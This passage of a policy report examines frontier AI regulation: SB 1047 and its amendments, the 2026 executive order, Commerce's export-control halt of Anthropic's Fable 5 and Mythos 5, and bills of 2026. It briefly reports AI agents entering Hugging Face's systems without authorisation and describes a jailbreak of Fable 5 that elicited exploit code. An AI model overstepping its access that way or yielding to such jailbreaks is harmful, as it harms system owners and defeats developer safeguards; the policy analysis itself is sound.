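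The third requirement was a safety protocol describing protections that would meet the developer's duty of reasonable care, a testing procedure, and the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. The testing procedure had to cover what others might later do with the model, such as fine-tuning it or using it to build another model. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and send that copy to the state Attorney General, who could ask for the full text.

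The developer had a second set of duties before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. It had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited the use or release.

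These duties covered internal use, which most of the federal proposals leave out. A company would have had to assess a new model before its engineers could use it to write code.

The bill required a senior executive to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General within 30 days of a model's first use or release, and every year while the model stayed in use. From 2026 the developer also had to hire an outside auditor each year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The developer had 72 hours to report any safety incident, such as stolen weights or a model acting without a user's request, that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

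The bill would have applied only partly to the Hugging Face breach. The checks before use would probably not have applied, because OpenAI was evaluating its agents. The security duties and the safety protocol would have been in force since before training. If the research model was large enough and the breach increased the risk of critical harm, OpenAI would have had three days to report the breach to the Attorney General.

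The bill also applied to operators of large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity and payment method, ask about its plans, and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using.

### The state could sue but not refuse

A developer that had met these duties could begin training without waiting for state approval. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, states that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". The bill's text supports this. It would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations and guidance, but not models or training runs, and it did not require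 any official to read the protocols.

The bill would have let the Attorney General sue developers for violations. If a violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The state could also have sought damages and a court order to stop the conduct. A developer whose poor protocol caused no such harm or threat would not have faced these penalties.

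To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how closely staff followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. A judge would therefore have been the first official to assess the protocol, possibly after an accident.

SB 1047 comes close to experiment-level review in its timing, because its duties applied to each model before training. But the developer judged its own plan, did not have to weigh the benefits or look for a safer way to get them, and could not be refused permission to train.

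### How the bill changed between February and August

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. A developer that could do so certified this under penalty of perjury to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department, and was exempt from most of the other duties. A developer that could not had to add safeguards, and could not start training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

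An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's pre-training safety determination a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that it has not trained. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) replied that the bill required developers only to decide whether they could make the determination. Most probably could not, and they could then train with safeguards in place. The coalition had misread the bill, but if most developers could train without making the determination, it looks nearly pointless.

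April amendments to Wiener's bill renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", and in June the Assembly privacy committee proposed removing it. The committee repeated the Chamber's objection and added that it made little sense to exempt some of the models the bill treated as risky.

The committee also proposed a requirement that came closer to pre-approval than anything else in the bill's history. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The auditor, a private firm, could have blocked a release by withholding the certificate, but only after training had finished. The final text replaced the certificate with the yearly audit.

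Wiener made the largest changes on 15 August. In July Anthropic had offered to support the bill if he replaced what it called "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Many of the amendments followed the company's suggestions, though Wiener did not accept all of them, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains the changes on behalf of one of the sponsors:

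- **The Frontier Model Division.** Wiener removed it because of complaints about excessive overhead. Anthropic had objected to its guidance in particular. The Government Operations Agency took over the compute thresholds, safety guidance and rules for auditors.
- **Penalties before harm.** The state could no longer fine a developer for a violation that had caused neither harm nor an imminent threat. Anthropic had asked for this too.
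- **Perjury.** Certifications became ordinary statements of compliance. Critics had claimed that a mistaken safety prediction could send a developer to jail. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so the claim was wrong, and existing law on false filings still applied after the change.
- **The legal standard.** "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care". Calvin attributes this to the difficulty of foreseeing every harm and does not name anyone who asked for it.
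- **Fine-tuning.** Open-source developers won the $10 million minimum.
- **Test plans.** Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training, only to record them before use or release.

The new legal standard probably made the bill weaker but easier to apply. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* predicts "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment", because courts have centuries of precedent on reasonable care. Removing the Division mattered more, because it would have reviewed the developers' certifications every year and advised the Attorney General on violations, and no one else was given that work.

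| | February | June committee proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Standard | Exclude hazardous capabilities, or add safeguards | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Outside check | Audits as appropriate | Auditor's certificate before use or release, from 2028 | Yearly audit, from 2026 |
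| Filings go to | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division, under a new board | Attorney General |

### The case for and against

The bill's supporters argued that developers had already promised much of what it required. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 to test models before release and protect their weights. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate that such safety requirements were vital. If the companies were sincere, SB 1047 would have added little to their burden beyond audits and legal exposure.

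Developers who publish their weights feared that they would have to build in a kill switch or be held responsible for what others did with their models. The final text limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls, but responsibility for modified copies was harder to resolve. The Assembly privacy committee noted that a model's behaviour can begin to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), while GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion, according to leaked and uncertain figures. Yet the original developer remained responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across that range of fine-tuning.

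The August amendments put the $10 million minimum into the definition of a fine-tuned "derivative" as well as that of a new covered model, which looks like a drafting mistake. Read literally, the bill would not have counted a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for a few thousand dollars as either one, so the duty to put safeguards on derivatives would not have applied to it. The protocol would still have had to address the risk of such changes. Drafters who want to spare small fine-tuners should exempt them from the duties but keep their models in the definition.

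Investors opposed the bill on behalf of startups. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener that it would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead. The direct burden on startups would have been small, because few spend $100 million on computing power for one model. Startups would have lost more if large companies had stopped publishing the model weights they build on.

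Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, raised a similar worry in a letter of 7 August, warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California", as CoinGeek reported. Incorporating elsewhere would not have exempted them, because the bill covered any company doing business in the state, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*. Companies could have withheld models from Californians, but losing such a large market would have been expensive. In a letter of 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August amendments were improvements but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

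OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter from its executive Jason Kwon, according to The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill*. OpenAI wanted Congress, rather than individual states, to set rules for frontier models. A single national rule would be simpler, but more than two years later Congress has not passed one.

Anthropic (2024) came to cautiously support the bill, writing in an August letter that publishing protocols, and letting courts consider them when assessing liability, gave companies a real incentive to think about foreseeable risks. It still disliked the auditing rules and the agency's guidance, which it saw as remnants of an approach that enforced rules before any harm occurred.

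Anthropic preferred deterrence, which works better for harms a developer can afford to compensate than for the catastrophes the bill addressed. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes will usually take care, but no company could compensate for mass casualties, and a $10 million penalty is small compared with $500 million of damage.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so the Assembly vote fell six short. The veto is the last action listed on the bill tracker FastDemocracy's page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for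 Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

Newsom's veto message objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", while smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system is used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He accepted that California might need to act without Congress, but wanted any law to be based on "empirical evidence and science", according to Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*.

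Wiener replied that the veto left developers of extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", The Verge reported. His next bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure, and Anthropic endorsed it.

### Was size the wrong trigger?

Newsom was right that a size threshold misses some dangerous models. Like Romney's framework, SB 1047 would not have covered specialised biology models below its size threshold. It would probably also have missed small reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-mini, which was released two weeks before the veto.

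The dollar test would have made this worse over time. At the rate of progress MIRI assumed, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10^26 model of September 2024 with about 10^25 operations. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold to that level from 2027. But if 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 10^25 would cost only $10 million, so the model would still have fallen short of the dollar test. The Assembly privacy committee had noticed that only the legislature could fix this.

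The February version of the bill would have partly met Newsom's objection, because it also covered smaller models whose performance was similar to that of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The Chamber's coalition criticized this definition as uncertain, and the Senate Judiciary Committee agreed that it was unclear who would choose the benchmarks. Legislators had removed the clause by June, partly to make the bill more predictable for industry, which left the final version more open to Newsom's objection than the first.

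His alternative, judging risk by where a system is deployed, has a larger gap. It makes sense for a model that screens loan applications or reads X-rays, but it misses someone who uses an ordinary chatbot to get help with a biological weapon, because that chatbot would not normally count as a high-risk deployment. It also misses models that have not been deployed, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

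Wiener defended the 10^26 threshold by arguing that no one had yet trained a model that large, that average performance rises predictably with compute, and that tests of existing models had shown warning signs. He used size to decide which developers had to run tests and did not claim that every large model was dangerous. The bill would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

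A drafter could keep a compute threshold as the first screen and add a lower one for biological models. The drafter could also base coverage on a developer's total spending on AI instead of the cost of a single run, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. This would still exempt small companies, but it would keep a large developer's models covered as computing gets cheaper.

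## Controlling releases without a new law: Washington in the summer of 2026

SB 1047 would have let California sue a developer but not deny one approval, and none of the federal bills described so far has become law. Yet in June 2026 the federal government used an export-control letter to force Anthropic to withdraw two models and an informal request to persuade OpenAI to limit the release of a third. In the same month President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

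### From Mythos to a cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could quickly find and exploit flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old. It gave the model to only a handful of partners. Officials and executives feared that attackers would soon use such models to find flaws faster than defenders could fix them.

The Commerce Department already had early access to new models. Its testing centre, CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the centre versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can measure the underlying model's capabilities. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI, with about 30 staff,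 had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements are voluntary, and the announcement mentions no power to delay a release.

The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, went much further. He told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order requiring models that might create vulnerabilities to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). Taken literally, that is model approval with the burden of proof on the developer. The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews and then dropped them, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

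The leaked draft order was milder than Hassett's remark. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before launch, and a clause barred interpreting the order as authorizing mandatory licensing. Some industry officials wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

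Trump was due to sign on 21 May, and the White House had invited the heads of the leading laboratories. He called off the ceremony that day, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had each spoken to the president since the previous evening. Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly feared that the voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory.

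Görgen, a Brazilian policy official, objects to the FDA comparison for another reason. The leaked draft assigned testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which works in secret. The FDA makes its rules after public comment, publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court. An intelligence agency may well be better at judging hacking tools, but a developer or customer would have little chance to dispute its findings.

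### What the order of 2 June created

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a test and a framework for using it.

The test is a classified benchmark of a model's ability to carry out or support cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The order avoids using a compute threshold, which would go out of date. However, the test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, and outsiders cannot check the answer.

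Under the framework, developers could voluntarily ask for that determination while a model was still in development, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", though several summaries describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so a model could reach the public much more than 30 days after the government first received it.

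The order imposes no consequences for a bad result or for refusing to take part. It is lighter than a notification requirement because developers do not have to tell the government anything.

The White House has relied ever since on section 3(c), which provides that nothing in section 3 shall be construed to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws and denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court. A department that already had a licensing power could still use it, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

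### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to block help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied wherever the person was and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

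The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS can send one without the public notice and comment that a new rule requires, and had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

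American customers lost access too, although the letter did not require it. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's own country, so a German engineer working in Texas would have needed a licence just like a customer in Berlin. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

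The effect of such a letter depends on how much a company knows about its users. A developer that verified citizenship at sign-up could have kept selling to Americans. That would suit a government worried about foreign spies, but it would do nothing about an American criminal who had got past the safeguards.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Sacks, who had worried in May about reviews becoming compulsory, gave the government's side in June. In his account, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and the company refused. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and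 said such assessments were CAISI's job rather than his bureau's.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the episode a misunderstanding. The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

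Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June, after two weeks of work with the government and Amazon. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Romney's bill would have used a similar test, comparing a model with what people could already do without it.

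Anthropic's account is more specific, but the company ran the comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony if CAISI's work was the basis for the directive, though strong safeguards can still have a weakness. A published finding would also have protected the government from suspicion about its motives, which outsiders had reason to question because the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk".

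### The terms on which access returned

Lutnick first relaxed the directive on 26 June, letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. The company described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models.

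On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, citing a review of "diversion risks", the chance that a technology will reach someone who should not have it. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. By the company's figures, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. It also promised to supply staff and computing power for joint research and to work towards a voluntary industry standard. The company presented these as its own commitments, some of which continued existing work. It is unclear whether officials had demanded any of them.

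The government also kept its influence after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic no longer needed permission to share Mythos 5, but said it was still coordinating with the government on access for additional partners in the United States and abroad.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in three versions, the most capable of which was called Sol. Only around 20 companies, each approved by the government, could use them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. It had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to vet each customer.

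*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of partners and that officials gave feedback. OpenAI's written announcement was more guarded than the press reports, saying only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying this would keep the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems.

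CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch, which OpenAI set for 9 July. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the June order as barring mandatory licensing.

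The official was right that no law required OpenAI to wait. But that does not explain why the company limited its flagship product to about 20 customers for nearly two weeks, when it had planned an open launch and disliked the restriction.

### Was this licensing in fact?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Its reason is that the directive against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. Dean Ball, who had left the administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules, and Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, called it a backdoor one.

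On paper, the official view is sound. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the June order leaves release dates to developers and gives the government no veto. Ordinary bargaining could also explain part of OpenAI's behaviour, since a company that expects to launch many more models has reasons to stay on good terms with officials. The Center infers the threat from the sequence of events and cites no direct one.

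Kessler's testimony strengthens its inference. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that developers who bypass the order's voluntary route now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict who can get their models, as S&P Global (2026) reported. A voluntary programme is compulsory in practice if a company can expect a penalty for staying out.

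The directive was an emergency order, since it came three days after the models went on sale, while the GPT-5.6 preview worked as model approval for one model and for 13 days. In the preview, officials looked at one case at a time and could ask for changes, as the pathogen group at HHS did. But HHS had published its criteria, whereas nobody outside the preview talks could tell what standards a model had to meet, or on what grounds officials accepted or refused a customer. The Center gives the example that an administration could secretly count the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. There is no sign that this happened, but the arrangement had no rule against it.

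A developer could also have refused and made the government defend its legal theory in court. Neither company did, so the strength of the arrangement still depends on whether Commerce had the power it used against Anthropic.

### The legal powers and their gaps

The main doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The customer sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the weights or the code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

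Commerce could make two arguments in reply. The first is that access gradually gives away part of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own on the answers (distillation). The second, suggested by Rozenshtein, is that some answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use attack tools. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both arguments strained. Export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though a determined engineer can work backwards to the source code. Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, without identifying any dangerous outputs.

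The regulation he cited also concerns military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, while the directive covered foreigners of every nationality. The case would be much stronger for weights, which a company can hand over, but they stay on the developer's servers when it sells access online.

Other existing powers have gaps of their own:

| Power | What it could support | What it lacks |
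|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | A licence before foreigners receive weights, and perhaps before they use a model | Clear authority over remote use, and any hold on use by Americans |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Sanctions on foreign dealings, including some cloud services | Authority over "informational materials", which the act exempts and which may include a model's answers |
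| Executive Order 13873, on foreign threats to communications technology | Limits on technology that foreign adversaries could exploit | A focus on exports, since its target is imports |
| Defense Production Act | Reports on training and testing, as under Biden's order | Any power to refuse in the version Biden used |
| Government contracts | Early testing as a condition of selling to agencies | Any hold on a developer that does not need the business |

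WilmerHale expects some terms of the June framework to reach companies through procurement standards and contracts. That could happen without any further vote or public rule on releases.

None of these powers came with a process designed for judging AI models. Kessler told the committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and did not need to, whereas the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. The letter set no standard that a safer version of Fable 5 could meet and no deadline for reconsidering the ban. Mayer Brown points out that BIS could do better under its existing rules by publishing a control in a category it keeps for new technologies, so that every developer would know which abilities worried the government.

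Court review is also weak. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the statute people usually use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger mostly has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made the first argument in a suit filed on 23 June, and also claimed that the models are exempt informational materials. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which gave it grounds to ask the court to dismiss the case without deciding either point. A company that loses its product for 18 days is unlikely to get a ruling in time to help.

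### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The June order's deadline for the voluntary framework fell at the start of August. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the document but declined to publish it, and several senators wrote to ask what was in it. Keeping the benchmark secret is easy to defend, since a detailed list of hacking tests might help attackers. It is much harder to justify hiding how long a review lasts, who chooses the trusted partners, or what a developer can do if it disagrees.

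The White House accord of 29 September, which Blumenthal criticised, was a voluntary safety pledge. It therefore could not give the government the power to stop a release, or give developers a right to appeal if officials tried.

The Center wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic had made a similar request on the day it lost access to its own models, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. The draft bill it offered lawmakers in October would have put such a power into law.

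## Approving in advance or ordering a halt: the bills of 2026

The Commerce Department halted Anthropic's models in June 2026 under a law written for exports. Between July and October, members of Congress and Anthropic proposed laws written for AI. The proposals differ on whether developers may work before the government makes a decision. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid work until the government permits it. The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft would let work continue until an official or a judge ordered a halt.

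The FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act and the Sanders–Casar bill have been introduced in Congress. Jayapal's proposal is an outline without bill text, and Anthropic's is a draft that the company has shown to lawmakers.

### A charter from Congress

Jayapal, a Seattle Democrat, released the National AI Charter Act on 1 October. The bill would require any AI company valued at $1 billion or more to get permission from Congress to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years.

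The charter is a developer licence with very broad conditions. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The board would have to include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and an independent chief safety officer would report to it. A chartered company could not own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, and it could not operate in search or social media. In their present form, Google and Meta could not hold charters.

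Under the framework, developers of high-risk systems would also have to demonstrate safety in an isolated government testing facility and get federal permission before release. Federal inspectors could trigger a company's emergency shutdown by direct order. Broadband Breakfast does not describe a permit for training runs, a deadline for decisions or an appeal. It reports that the framework does not define "AI company", so a hospital group that trains its own X-ray model could not tell whether it needed a charter.

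Jayapal models her proposal on national banks, but an office in the Treasury now charters those banks without a vote in Congress. A vote on each large company would be much less predictable. Congress chartered the first Bank of the United States directly, and the bank closed in 1811 after renewal failed by one vote in each chamber. A developer could likewise meet every safety condition and lose its charter for reasons unrelated to safety, or because Congress never held a vote.

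### A pause until a new department writes the rules

Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced their bill on 23 September. It starts with a ban on developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, which no permission could lift. The sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

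Other advanced AI development would stop until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules and a model review process. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the rules could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

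The sponsors' summaries give no end date for the pause and no size or ability threshold for an "advanced" model. During the pause, no developer could get permission, however much evidence it had, because there would be nobody to grant it. AI companies and a president who wanted AI to advance would therefore have a strong reason to get the department running, but a president who wanted the pause to last could leave it unstaffed.

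The definition of superintelligence has already changed once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar issued in early September, also included systems that match people across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Models already on sale might have fit that definition.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives quite different criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. The firm may have merged the ban with a separate list, since Casar said the bill would also halt dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons or building new AI without humans. The difference matters because the department would supervise the destruction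 of any superintelligence. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without authorisation, so a ban based on that ability alone could require the destruction of a model that already exists.

The sponsors justify a pause by pointing to the companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as saying they would stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and claims that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. That last claim is too strong, because OpenAI had held back its largest planned training run the month before. But OpenAI itself chose when to stop and restart, and the sponsors want a public authority to make that choice.

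Some people inside the laboratories support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who endorsed it because he thinks superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". The day before the bill appeared, President Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. He probably meant AI in general, since in the same speech he ordered officials to replace the word "artificial" with "super".

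Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, plans a narrower one. According to Crowell & Moring, his Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, until Congress or regulators had put federal guardrails in place. Employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties. The bill would restrict ordinary development less than the Sanders–Casar pause would, but officials would need a way to test whether a model can improve itself before it has been allowed to do so.

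### The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike Biden's order, it explicitly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Officials could raise the threshold but could not lower it to keep up with better training methods.

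A developer's duties would increase with its revenue and AI spending. One with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish and follow a safety protocol, hire a yearly auditor and register with the Commerce Department. It could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration, but officials could not refuse to register a developer that filed the form and paid the fee. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need one of the licensed private verifiers from the June draft. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a comparison that most of the other schemes leave out. It could recommend changes but could not block a model.

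The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to any developer of a frontier model, whatever its size. The order could suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary could, for example, bar a developer from offering a model to one group of customers, or block the model until the developer added a particular safeguard.

The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm must come through one of three routes:

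- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

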